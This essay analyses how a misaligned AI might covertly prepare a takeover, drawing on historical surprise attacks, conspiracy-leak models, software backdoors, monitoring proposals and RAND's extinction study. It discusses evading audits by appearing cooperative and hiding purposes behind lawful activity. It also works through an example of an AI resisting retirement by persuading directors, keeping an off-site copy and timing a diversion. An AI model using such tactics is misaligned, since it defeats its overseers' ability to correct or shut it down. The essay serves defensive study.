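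By then there were many warning signs. An American review in December 1973, quoted in Penney (2012), *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, found that the evidence had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive. According to Brookings, King Hussein of Jordan secretly visited Israel on 25 September and warned that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, argues that the US National Security Agency had concluded by September that Egypt would attack in early October. However, the agency was not allowed to issue finished assessments. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern who had expected war since September briefed the CIA on 4 October and met with scepticism.

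Hours before the attack, the CIA said in a bulletin quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that Egypt's exercises might be larger and more realistic than earlier ones but did not look like preparations for an offensive. During the night, an Egyptian source told Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would start the next day. Israel had received warnings for months but believed them only in the last few hours before the attack. It began to call up its reservists that morning, but its plans assumed at least 48 hours' notice.

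Some readers of takeover scenarios make a similar assumption about AI, that it wouldn't attack until it could do without human workers. This is plausible for a cautious AI with large ambitions, but like the conception, it is a guess about the attacker's aims and appetite for risk, and it could mislead people. In Clymer's story, U3 attacks years before it can survive without people.

### Two recent covert operations

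In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Mossad had built explosives into blew up in the hands and pockets of members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and party that Iran supports. The accounts come mainly from anonymous officials and from former agents proud of their work, so the details deserve some caution. The Washington Post (2024) reported that Mossad began getting rigged walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015 and used them only to eavesdrop for nine years. Mossad came up with the pager plan in 2022, and Hezbollah started handing the pagers out in February 2024.

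Hezbollah had turned to simple devices because it feared that Israel could track its phones, and this precaution made it eager to buy the pagers that Israel had rigged with explosives. Israeli officials believe that Hezbollah took some of the pagers apart and may have X-rayed them, but its members still carried them for seven months without discovering the explosives.

Most of Israel's senior elected officials first learned of the devices on 12 September, when the country's leaders met to discuss action against Hezbollah. Intelligence officials warned that discovery was becoming more likely, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu eventually approved the attack. CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots* likewise reports that hints of suspicion within Hezbollah prompted the approval. The pagers exploded on 17 September and the walkie-talkies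 a day later. The explosions killed about 30 people, including two children, and injured around 3,000.

The timing fits Axelrod's argument that the owner of a secret resource should use it sooner when it becomes less likely to last. But in his model with Iliev, a resource gives its owner nothing in a year when it goes unused, whereas Mossad learned from the walkie-talkies every year that it waited. An AI with trusted access to an organisation could likewise learn from that access before acting, so it would give up less by waiting.

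Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb was a drone attack on Russian bombers at airbases far from the front. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation took "one year, six months, and nine days" from the start of planning, according to Axios' *How Ukraine's "Spiderweb" ensnared Russia* (2025). That would mean planning started on about 22 November 2023. Ukrainian operatives worked inside Russia for months without being caught. On 1 June 2025 they targeted five bases, according to Janes' *Activity analysis*, but one strike failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

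Ukraine claimed to have hit 34% of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. Janes, a defence intelligence company, had counted 129 of these aircraft before the attack, so the claim amounts to about 44. Outside estimates of the number hit were lower.

No public account identifies the first sign that Russia could have noticed. The Kyiv Independent found observers of drone technology who say they saw such an operation coming. Russia might have built shelters for its bombers if it had shared their expectation, but its police still would not have known which vehicle to search. Defenders can act on a general expectation like this long before they have evidence of a particular plot, and it may be the only early warning they get of an AI takeover.

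### The ratio of preparation to action

Each attack took far longer to prepare than its opening strike lasted, but the ratio between the two depends heavily on when preparation is counted as starting.

| Attack | Opening blow | Ratio from first planning | Ratio from another start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | 2 hours | 4,000 to 1 (334 days from Yamamoto's letter) | 380 to 1 (32 days from the navy's operational order of 5 November) |
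| October 1973 | About 1 day | 350 to 1 (347 days from Sadat's instruction) | 5 to 1 (5 days from the exercise that covered the final build-up) |
| Pagers | About 1 day | 800 to 1 (roughly 800 days from the idea for the pagers) | 3,400 to 1 (roughly nine years from the first walkie-talkies) |
| Spiderweb | Less than 1 day | More than 550 to 1 (557 days from Zelensky's date) | More than 180 to 1 (if the work inside Russia took six months) |

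The two figures for 1973 differ by a factor of about 70, although both start dates are defensible. Sadat gave his instruction in 1972, but for most of the following year he could have cancelled the attack without anyone noticing. One could also start earlier than the table does, with the years when Egypt rebuilt its army after its defeat in 1967.

Experts whom Biesecker, El Deeb and Parvini (2024) consulted on the day of the first explosions guessed that the pager attack had taken several months to two years to plan. Three days later, Israel Hayom's *Hezbollah pager attack result of 15-year planning* (2024) cited an unnamed source who put it at 15 years. If that figure is right, it may include time spent setting up front companies that at first had no connection with pagers. It is similarly hard to say when preparation for the walkie-talkie attack began, because Mossad used the devices for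 listening long before it used them as bombs.

The end point is also uncertain. The Washington Post's account suggests that the first wave of pager explosions lasted about a minute. With two years of preparation, the ratio of preparation to action is then roughly a million to one. If the opening blow instead lasted until 27 September, when Israel bombed the bunker of Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, the ratio is about 80 to one.

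These ratios don't help a defender much. In 1973 Israel needed 48 hours to prepare its defense and left itself about ten, and it would have been just as short of time if Sadat had planned for ten years or ten weeks.

### Why surprise rarely settles a war

Wirtz concludes that those who rely on surprise may win a battle but rarely win the war. Japan is his main example. Six months after Pearl Harbor, its navy tried to ambush the Americans near Midway, but American intelligence uncovered the plan and Japan suffered a disastrous defeat. Northridge writes that Pearl Harbor crippled America's power to retaliate for more than a year. The attack may have delayed a full offensive against Japan for that long, but Midway suggests that the American fleet could still fight.

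The raid missed the American aircraft carriers, which were at sea, and the fuel stores and repair yards survived. Six of the eight battleships in the harbour eventually returned to service. Japan could not reach the factories on the mainland, and the attack ended most American opposition to joining the war.

Israel also recovered. In mid-October 1973 its forces crossed the canal in the other direction, and by the end of the fighting they had surrounded an Egyptian army. Even so, Egypt's surprise attack was not a failure. The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* reports that Egypt's national security adviser privately told Henry Kissinger that Egypt had no plans to advance further. Kissinger and President Nixon considered letting the war end with a limited Egyptian victory. *The Crossing of the Suez Canal* credits the offensive with breaking a stalemate and creating the conditions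 for peace, and Egypt later regained all of Sinai by treaty.

Surprise worked for Sadat because he wanted something that Israel could give up and still survive. An AI takeover would demand far more. An AI with a smaller aim, such as a guarantee against deletion, might be able to use a limited surprise to force a negotiation, as Egypt did, but it would have to expect people to look for a way to shut it down during the talks.

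The pager attack on Hezbollah is the best evidence that a surprise attack can be decisive. USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah* calls the explosions the largest single blow to the group. Nasrallah died ten days later, and a ceasefire took effect at the end of November. A former Mossad agent who helped run the operation told CBS News that it was the tipping point of the war. He may be right, but Israel was the stronger side and followed the explosions with a large bombing campaign and an invasion. An AI weaker than its opponents would have nothing comparable to follow up with.

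Operation Spiderweb did not end the war in Ukraine either. Global Voices' *How the impact of 'Operation Spiderweb' is reshaping Russia's war on Ukraine* (2025) treats the operation as part of an escalation. Russia would struggle to replace the bombers it lost, but it could keep fighting without them.

The United States and Israel also learned from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 attack. Armed forces are often readier to reform after a costly defeat than after a decisive victory, according to the foreword to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. A victim that can recover from a surprise attack may therefore be harder to surprise again.

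### A plan aimed at recovery

An obvious objection to taking reassurance from this record is that a competent AI would know it too, and would plan to destroy or capture whatever people could use to recover. Japan didn't try to destroy American industry because it had no way to do so.

The reply is correct about what the AI would want, but it means the AI has to do much more. Any one of many groups could organise a recovery, including governments, armies, power companies and teams of engineers with a few working machines. Suppose there are 20 such groups and the AI has an independent 95% chance of disabling each. Its chance of disabling all 20 is only about 36% (0.95²⁰). To raise that to 90%, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% against each group. By comparison, Ukraine had 18 months to plan and failed at one base out of five.

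The AI would also have to spare the things it needs. An army can bomb an enemy power station without cutting off its own electricity, but an AI may depend on the same grid as the people it is attacking. It would then have to build its own supply first or take over the existing one intact. Either would lengthen the preparation and probably give defenders more signs to find.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. Hezbollah lost thousands of devices in a minute or so because they all came from one supplier. If 20 governments and power companies ran on copies of the same AI system, copies with the same hidden aim could disable them all together, and 36% would be far too low. Even without an attack, the kind of dependence that Yampolskiy describes might take away people's ability to recover. The victims in the four military cases could still recover after the opening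 blow, but people in *AI 2027* have lost that ability years before the attack.

Governments have previously had to prepare for an attack that could leave them unable to recover. A nuclear first strike might have destroyed the victim's means of striking back, perhaps with only minutes of warning. The nuclear powers improved their warning systems, but they also put missiles on submarines so that some would survive even if the warning failed. The equivalent against an AI would be communications, power supplies and trained people that don't depend on the system they are meant to protect against. These reserves would do little good if an AI had already persuaded the people in charge that they were unnecessary.

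### Attacks that defenders prevented

All four attacks took place, so they are a poor sample of prepared attacks, just as launched coups are a poor sample of plots. If a warning leads the defender to mobilise and the attacker then cancels, the warning looks mistaken. Betts takes this point from the historian Avi Shlaim, who noted that a warning that succeeds in this way would be visible only "in the falsification of its predictions".

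Elazar's warning of an Egyptian attack in May 1973 may have been accurate when he gave it, but he lost credibility when no attack came. Sadat later wrote that he had no intention of attacking that spring and had staged the crisis to mislead Israel. Some historians believe instead that Sadat postponed a real attack.

Prevented attacks become famous mainly when a public confrontation follows. In the spring of 1962, Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba. An American spy plane photographed the sites in October, before all of the missiles were ready. The United States had time to blockade the island and negotiate, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. If he had learned of the photographs early and quietly turned his ships around, the episode might be little known, and the CIA's September estimate that such a deployment was unlikely would look like good judgement.

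Nobody knows how many prepared attacks ended in that way, so the famous cases can't show how often long, secret preparation succeeds. An AI developer that withdraws a system on ambiguous evidence would usually have the same doubt. Unlike Israel with Sadat, it could examine the system afterwards. But unless the examination found a clear plan, critics would have good reason to call the withdrawal a false alarm.

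## How long can such preparation stay hidden?

How long a misaligned AI can risk preparing in secret depends largely on its discovery hazard, the yearly rate at which a hidden plan is likely to be discovered. Researchers can't calculate this rate from records of coup plots and surprise attacks, because nobody knows how many plans ended undetected. The best-known attempt to calculate such a rate concerns conspiracies in general. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked how long thousands of people could have kept quiet about a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer.

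### Grimes's model

Grimes assumes that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. One leak is enough. The group's discovery hazard is then

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the probability that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

To estimate p, he took three real scandals and assumed that each had a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), ran for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. A 50% chance of exposure over six years means a hazard of about 0.12 per year, or (ln 2)/6. Dividing that by the agency's 30,000 staff gives a p of about four in a million.

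| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes uses the lowest figure because it favours the conspirators. The next table applies his formula to groups of different sizes, at his lowest and highest rates.

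| People who know | Exposed within five years, p = 4.09 per million | Exposed within five years, p = 245 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

A group of 20 is fairly safe at either rate. One of the hazards used in the earlier model of when an AI should act was 0.1 per year. A plot would face that hazard if about 26,000 people knew of it at the lower rate, or 430 at the higher.

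Grimes's paper originally contained a mathematical error about groups that shrink as their members die. Its curves showed the probability that a secret had been exposed rising and then falling, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader, nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) integrates the changing hazard φ over time, which gives the probability of exposure as L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt). The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, stay the same. For a single event whose participants then die off, the corrected model puts the risk of exposure within ten years above 5% if more than about 1,328 people took part, compared with around 650 in the original paper.

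### How reliable the leak rate is

Grimes's group sizes are mostly guesses. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes counted the NSA's whole workforce "from director down to janitor". If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the estimated leak rate per person would be 100 times higher. Grimes overcounted deliberately to get the lowest plausible rate.

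His choice of cases pushes p up instead, since all three secrets came out. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) points out that nobody can count the conspiracies that are still secret. Suppose that for every programme like PRISM that came out within six years, nine similar ones did not. The chance of exposure in that time would be 10% instead of 50%, and p would be about seven times lower. Grimes concedes that his sample may be biased but thinks his generous headcounts outweigh the bias. He may be right, but neither error can be measured, and his own estimates of p differ by a factor of 60.

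Hagen also disputes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, a technician at the phone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little came of it. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in scientific journals, and the study still ran for 40 years. Grimes counts only the last 25, arguing that the study became unethical once penicillin could cure the men. Hagen replies that the doctors had deceived their patients from the start. Counting all 40 years would lower that estimate of p from 4.2 to about 2.6 per million. Hagen's objections based on Grimes's own cases are good, but some of his other examples, such as disputed confessions to political assassinations, are much weaker.

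Treating leaks as independent events is also a problem. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes the process as "memoryless", which means a group that has kept quiet for 20 years is as likely to leak next year as a new one. In practice, people watch each other. One resignation may prompt three more, or fear of prison may keep everyone silent.

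Groups also differ in how well they keep secrets. Suppose half of all conspiracies have an exposure hazard of 0.02 per year and half have 0.5. After ten years, 41% will still be secret, nearly all of them from the low-hazard half. A calculation from the average hazard, 0.26, would give only 7%. An average leak rate is therefore a poor guide to the most careful plotters, whom defenders most need to worry about.

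### If few people know the aim

Grimes notes that N should include only people who know about the deception. In most published takeover scenarios, hardly any of the AI's human helpers do. A laboratory technician who believes she is working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease can report an odd order, but she can't reveal the plan because she doesn't know about it. If five people know the aim, they would pose very little danger to the plan, since the formula puts the risk of exposure over ten years at 0.02% at Grimes's lowest rate and 1.2% at his highest.

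It is unclear how to count copies of one AI when estimating how long a plan can stay secret. If the copies really share a goal, none of them has a reason to leak the plan deliberately, but they work in different settings, and any of them might write something revealing by accident. If 100,000 copies each had an independent yearly chance of four in a million of giving the plan away, the chance of exposure within five years would be about 86%. Nobody knows the real rate for AIs, and a slip only matters if someone reads and understands it.

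Copies also change what an investigator learns from a test. If an interview technique has a 50% chance of exposing any one human plotter, using it on ten plotters who react independently will expose at least one 99.9% of the time. But if a test has a 50% chance of working on a particular kind of AI, and all copies react alike, testing 1,000 of them still has a 50% chance of success. On the other hand, a developer that finds a hidden aim in one copy has found it in all of them, whereas arresting one human plotter may leave the rest at large.

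Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders altogether. For an AI with few human confidants, that may be most of the hazard.

### Two long preparations in computer networks

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the arrival of a contributor using the name Jia Tan to 29 October 2021. Tan gained the developers' trust and, as The Intercept (2024) reports, became co-maintainer with the program's founder and could add code without approval. In February 2024, a new version included a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that used it.

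Andres Freund, a software engineer, exposed the backdoor on 29 March, two years and five months after Tan's arrival. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that he was not looking for a backdoor but had noticed a few odd symptoms over the previous weeks, including remote logins that used too much processing power. Linux distributors withdrew the program before it reached most of the systems that people rely on. Grimes's model would not have covered this discovery, because no accomplice had talked.

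The Volt Typhoon intrusions went on for longer. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state, which denies involvement. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) and its partners reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. In a fact sheet the next month, CISA (2024) and its partners assessed that the group was positioning itself to disrupt or destroy American critical infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. They published this assessment before any such attack.

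These cases show that preparation can stay hidden for years, even in systems that many competent people use or defend. Like the famous coups and surprise attacks, they don't show how often this happens.

### Hidden acts and hidden purposes

Volt Typhoon had to conceal its access, because a network operator who finds intruders removes them. Tan concealed very little for most of his time on XZ Utils. The developers could see his contributions and knew he was gaining authority, but they didn't know his purpose. There was no malicious act for them to discover until he added the backdoor in the last few weeks.

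A misaligned AI could do much of its preparation through lawful activities that are routine for ordinary companies. An AI that runs a logistics company, for example, might hire two former officials, lobby for quicker approval of data centres and offer cheap payroll services to three cities. Much of this would be public. A register of lobbyists would list the lobbying, and an auditor who checked the payroll contracts would find that the cities were getting a good deal.

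The warning time in this case might be several years, but nobody may recognise the lobbying as a sign until much later. More surveillance wouldn't necessarily help, because the defenders already have the facts. They need a way to tell this company from the others.

Even after the agencies that investigated Volt Typhoon found the intruders, they had to infer what the access was for. They relied partly on the choice of targets, many of which had little value for ordinary spying.

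### How much a sign should count

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here using odds. The odds of guilt after seeing a sign equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how often the sign appears among guilty actors divided by how often it appears among innocent ones.

Suppose one of 1,000 AI-run companies has a hidden plan to seize power. That company has a 90% chance of lobbying the government, and each of the others has a 60% chance. Learning that a company lobbies then raises the probability that it has a plan from 0.1% to 0.15%. An official who investigated every company that lobbied would investigate about 600, and at most one of them would have a plan.

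A rarer sign does better. Suppose a certain sign, such as buying far more computing power than the business can use, appears in half the companies with a plan and in 10% of the rest. It multiplies the odds by five. If a company shows several signs of this strength, and they are independent, the probability rises quickly:

| Independent signs | Probability of a hidden plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
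| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 76% |

None of the five signs would justify much on its own, as with the scattered signals before Pearl Harbor.

The calculation can easily mislead, though. If all five signs have the same innocent cause, such as a new investor who wants the company to grow fast, they provide little more evidence than one sign would, and the probability falls back towards 0.5%.

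It also matters how many signs the official looked for. Suppose she checked 20, all of the same strength, and found five. The 15 missing signs are evidence too, because a company with a plan would show ten on average. The 20 results together multiply the odds of a plan by about 0.46, so the company looks slightly less suspicious than before. An investigator who reported only the five hits would put the probability of a plan at 76%, even though the full results lower it. The missing signs are weaker evidence if the AI could have suppressed them, but they still count.

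### Proposals for early warning

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI has tried to work out what a warning system for loss of control could detect. Its model divides the work AI does to build future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if better audits would later flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce more of the same in successor systems. In the model, cooperative work also creates some uncooperative work by accident. Monitoring finds some of the uncooperative work, and developers fix some of what the monitoring finds.

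Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The estimates are very uncertain, so it also ran the model many times with different values. About 35% of these simulated worlds ended well.

It then examined how much an observer could learn from the misbehaviour that audits detect. When AI contributes as much to AI development as human researchers do, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60% if audits detect no more misbehaviour than they do today, and falls to 29% if they detect more. The same evidence is more informative when AI contributes five times as much as humans, with figures of 79% and 22%.

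In the previous example's terms, a reassuring reading at parity multiplies the odds of a good outcome by nearly three, and the later reading multiplies them by about seven. But under EleutherAI's central assumption about growth, the later reading comes about a year after parity. Among the simulated worlds in which the uncooperative share ends above 20%, the fastest quarter pass 20% within about five months of parity. In that quarter, defenders who waited for the later reading would be too late to keep the share below 20%.

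A slow decline in oversight could plausibly attract less attention than a fast one. When EleutherAI adapted its model to *AI 2027*, the abrupt appearance of a misaligned system produced a hump in observed misbehaviour, because the system needed time to weaken the monitoring. A smooth rise to the same end point left no obvious sign. However, EleutherAI had to assume very poor monitoring to construct the smooth case and doesn't present it as likely.

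EleutherAI warns that "a clean record never certifies safety". In its simulations, every good path has a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. The model is probably even less useful for detecting a single patient AI with a hidden plan, because it tracks how common misbehaviour is. An AI that did excellent work for three years to gain trust would look cooperative in most audits until it acted.

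A more promising proposal is to keep old models, along with records of the work they did, and examine them again as audits improve. EleutherAI predicts that newer audits of the same model will turn up more misbehaviour, and finds support for this in Anthropic's published reports. If improved audits eventually stopped finding anything new, developers would have some reason to think they had found most of the misbehaviour. The results would arrive late, perhaps after the developer had retired the model, but they would still be useful if its successors had inherited its aim or were continuing its preparations.

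Other proposals concern governments. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to a loss of control. In their scenario, an AI speeds up AI research tenfold, and its developer's evaluators can't tell whether it is planning to deceive them. Some employees are worried but don't know whom to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with staff at the leading developers, perhaps monthly, and a hotline whose operators would recognise an AI emergency. They also wanted regular drills and auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

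Interviews and hotlines give employees a way to report what they know, but they would do little to uncover an AI's purpose if no human knew it. Monthly interviews might also be too slow, since the AI in the scenario could surpass top human scientists within a few days to a few months. Resident auditors would notice changes sooner, and drills could speed up the response to any warning. The plan for the first 48 hours was to halt the system's development, secure the model and assemble experts.

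Wasil and colleagues also suggested agreeing in advance on red lines that would trigger a response. This may be the best way to deal with hidden goals, because a red line works regardless of the system's goals, like the rule about budgets and rosters in the bus example. Officials would sometimes halt a harmless system, so the red lines would have to be set where few harmless systems cross them.

Some of the arrangements that the 2024 study relied on did not last. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report their safety tests to the federal government. A few months later, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute and changed its emphasis. California, however, enacted a law in September 2025 that protects whistleblowers at large AI developers and requires the companies to report serious safety incidents to the state.

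A resident inspector with the privileged access that Wasil and colleagues proposed would also need the right to send data to the government even if the company would rather withhold it. Anthropic, for example, redacted data from METR's report.

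## What does acting on several routes at once gain and cost?

Every extra route in an AI's plan gives inspectors something more to find. A combined plan, which prepares two or more routes and uses them together, therefore benefits the AI only if the gains outweigh the added risk of discovery.

### Substitute, enabling and diverting routes

Suppose a company plans to retire an AI system that intends to keep running. The system has persuaded several directors to vote against retirement, and it also has a copy on servers outside the company. The copy is a substitute route, because it will still run if persuasion fails and the vote goes against the system.

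Now suppose the copy won't be ready for another month, and a director who trusts the system persuades the others to postpone the vote until then. Persuasion is an enabling route here because it gives the copy enough time without having to win the vote.

A diverting route keeps the defenders busy. The company's engineers discover the copy the same morning the payroll system fails. They have ten hours before the copy is beyond their reach, and each problem takes six hours to solve, so they can solve only one in time. The payroll failure helps the AI even if the engineers later repair it completely. But it has to happen at the right moment, because a day earlier it might have put the engineers on alert, as the first wave at Pearl Harbor alerted the island's gunners to the second.

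Published scenarios rely heavily on routes that make other routes possible. In *AI 2027*, the AI can attack only because years of persuasion have given it robots and factories. Clymer's story also uses a war between the United States and China as a diversion.

### The arithmetic of a combined plan

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each route takes two years to prepare and has an independent 50% chance of working. Each also adds 0.1 per year to the discovery hazard, and if any route is discovered, the whole plan ends. A plan with n routes stays hidden for the two years with probability e^(−0.2n), by the survival formula in the earlier model of a waiting AI.

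| Routes prepared | Plan stays hidden | Overall success if any one route is enough | Overall success if the AI needs every route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 55% | 48% | 7% |
| 4 | 45% | 42% | 3% |

Having three routes that can each succeed alone raises the AI's chance of success from 41% to 48%, but a plan that needs all three routes succeeds only 7% of the time. Two substitute routes do slightly better than three, because the third adds more risk of discovery than chance of success.

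A route that enables another has to help it a lot to be worth preparing. If recruiting allies raises another route's chance of success from 50% to 60%, the AI does slightly worse than it would without them, and the break-even point is about 61%. If the allies raise that chance to 90%, the AI's overall chance is 60%, which is better than any plan in the table.

These results depend on the routes failing independently, and they often wouldn't. For example, three routes that all run from one data centre stop together when somebody switches it off. Suppose a shared factor like this decides all three routes at once half the time, and they are otherwise independent. A plan with three substitute routes, any one of which is enough, then succeeds 38% of the time, which is worse than a plan with a single route. If the routes always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 27% of the time. Correlation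 helps a plan that needs all three routes. Its chance of success rises from 7% when the routes are independent to 17% when a shared factor decides them half the time, and to 27% when they always succeed or fail together.

The table's figures also rest on the assumption that discovering one route exposes the rest. That is reasonable if investigators find the AI's hidden aim, since they would then look for everything else it had been doing. But they may miss the aim, as in the Sable story. If discovering a route removed only that route, three substitutes would succeed 79% of the time. A combined plan can therefore be much stronger or much weaker than a single route, and you can't tell which from the number of routes alone.

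### Whether copies coordinate better than people

Human plotters lose time and secrecy when they try to coordinate the parts of a plan. Each group has to know enough to act at the right moment, and people who know more can reveal more. If three groups each have an independent 90% chance of moving on time, all three will do so only about 73% of the time.

Copies of one AI may avoid much of this trouble. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes that an AI able to do any remote worker's job arrives around 2036. He estimates that the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, enough to work on every route at once. Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, but he assumes without argument that they share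 a goal and cooperate.

*Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* suggests that copies could coordinate without communicating, because each knows that the others reason as it does. This works only if they also have the same information. A copy in a bank and a copy in a shipping firm may reason identically but see different things, and so disagree about whether today is the right day to act. To agree, they would have to exchange messages, which defenders might be able to read.

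Cooperation also takes skill, and AI systems have been bad at it. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents sharing a programming job did worse than one agent doing all of it. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Models that communicated more made fewer conflicting changes, but communication didn't make them more successful. But these models were from 2025, and by July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents could cooperate in a real attack on another company.

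Copies of an AI are easy to coordinate because they are similar, but that similarity also makes their failures correlated. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies that each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs. He concludes that about ten minds would decide almost everything. If one of those minds misjudges how people will react, its copies will probably make the same mistake on every route.

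### What stays slow

Extra copies do little for the parts of a plan that depend on physical work or on people. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a powerful AI that has no body but can use a computer to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment, order materials and direct people. It could design new robots, but somebody would still have to build the first ones.

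A plan that needs every route has to wait for the slowest one. A thousand copies of an AI might design a factory in an afternoon, but the concrete would still need weeks to harden, and the planning committee might not meet until the next month. Persuasion can shorten some of these delays, as with the special economic zones in *AI 2027*, but not all of them.

AIs also depend on infrastructure that people run. Cold Takes accepts that if AIs' hostile aims became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore want property safe from shutdown, perhaps in the names of human allies. Finding those allies and buying the property would add to the preparation, and each purchase could be another sign of the plan.

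### What RAND found an AI would need

The American research organisation RAND studied these requirements in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They assessed whether an AI could cause extinction, without considering whether it would try.

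RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They could not rule out extinction by pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population, so the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers judged that mass production of extremely potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as saying that AI's role in this was unclear.

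Whatever the method, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. In RAND's account, the AI needs both persuasion and physical control, so neither can substitute for the other. That makes the plan much harder than a list of separate dangers suggests. But multiplying the separate chances of success would probably overstate the difficulty, since an AI that was very good at one would probably be good at the others.

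According to The Sociable, the report also noted that a capable attacker might combine several weapons so that no single one had to reach everybody. A collapsed society would also be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. But mass deaths would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI currently depends on, so the AI might disable itself before finishing.

RAND's standard is extinction, which is much more than an AI takeover requires. An AI that permanently ruled eight billion living people would also have taken over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes long-term planning, concealment, access to real-world systems and resistance to shutdown in its list for loss of control, but not surviving without people.

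Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI could take control first and kill people later, without hurrying. If its control is permanent, it could kill by simple means, as the perpetrators of past genocides did. This is a good reply to RAND's argument about isolated survivors, but it doesn't explain how the AI would gain control, which would still require persuasion and access to physical systems.

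The study's method is also limited because three people examined three known threats, while MIRI expects a superintelligence to prefer strategies nobody has foreseen, since they are harder to defend against. RAND's list of needs is more useful than its verdicts on particular weapons, because somebody would have to obtain and maintain even an unforeseen weapon.

### Whether defenders also gain from the wait

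The AI in *AI 2027* waits more than two years after winning the trust of governments, and technology advances enormously in that time. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the AI gets nearly all the military benefit of these advances in the story. He points out that the scenario predicts cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people are still defenceless against a biological attack in 2030. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by then, he argues, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

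He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5, which multiply to 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined cut and says it would stop even measles. But a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so only the upper part of that range would clearly stop it. After a tenfold cut, each person would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, and the disease would keep spreading.

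Buterin also expects cybersecurity to favour defenders eventually, because developers with good AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have their own AI that runs on their devices and acts in their interests. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses a similar argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. LeCun expects personal assistants to block manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects new techniques to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

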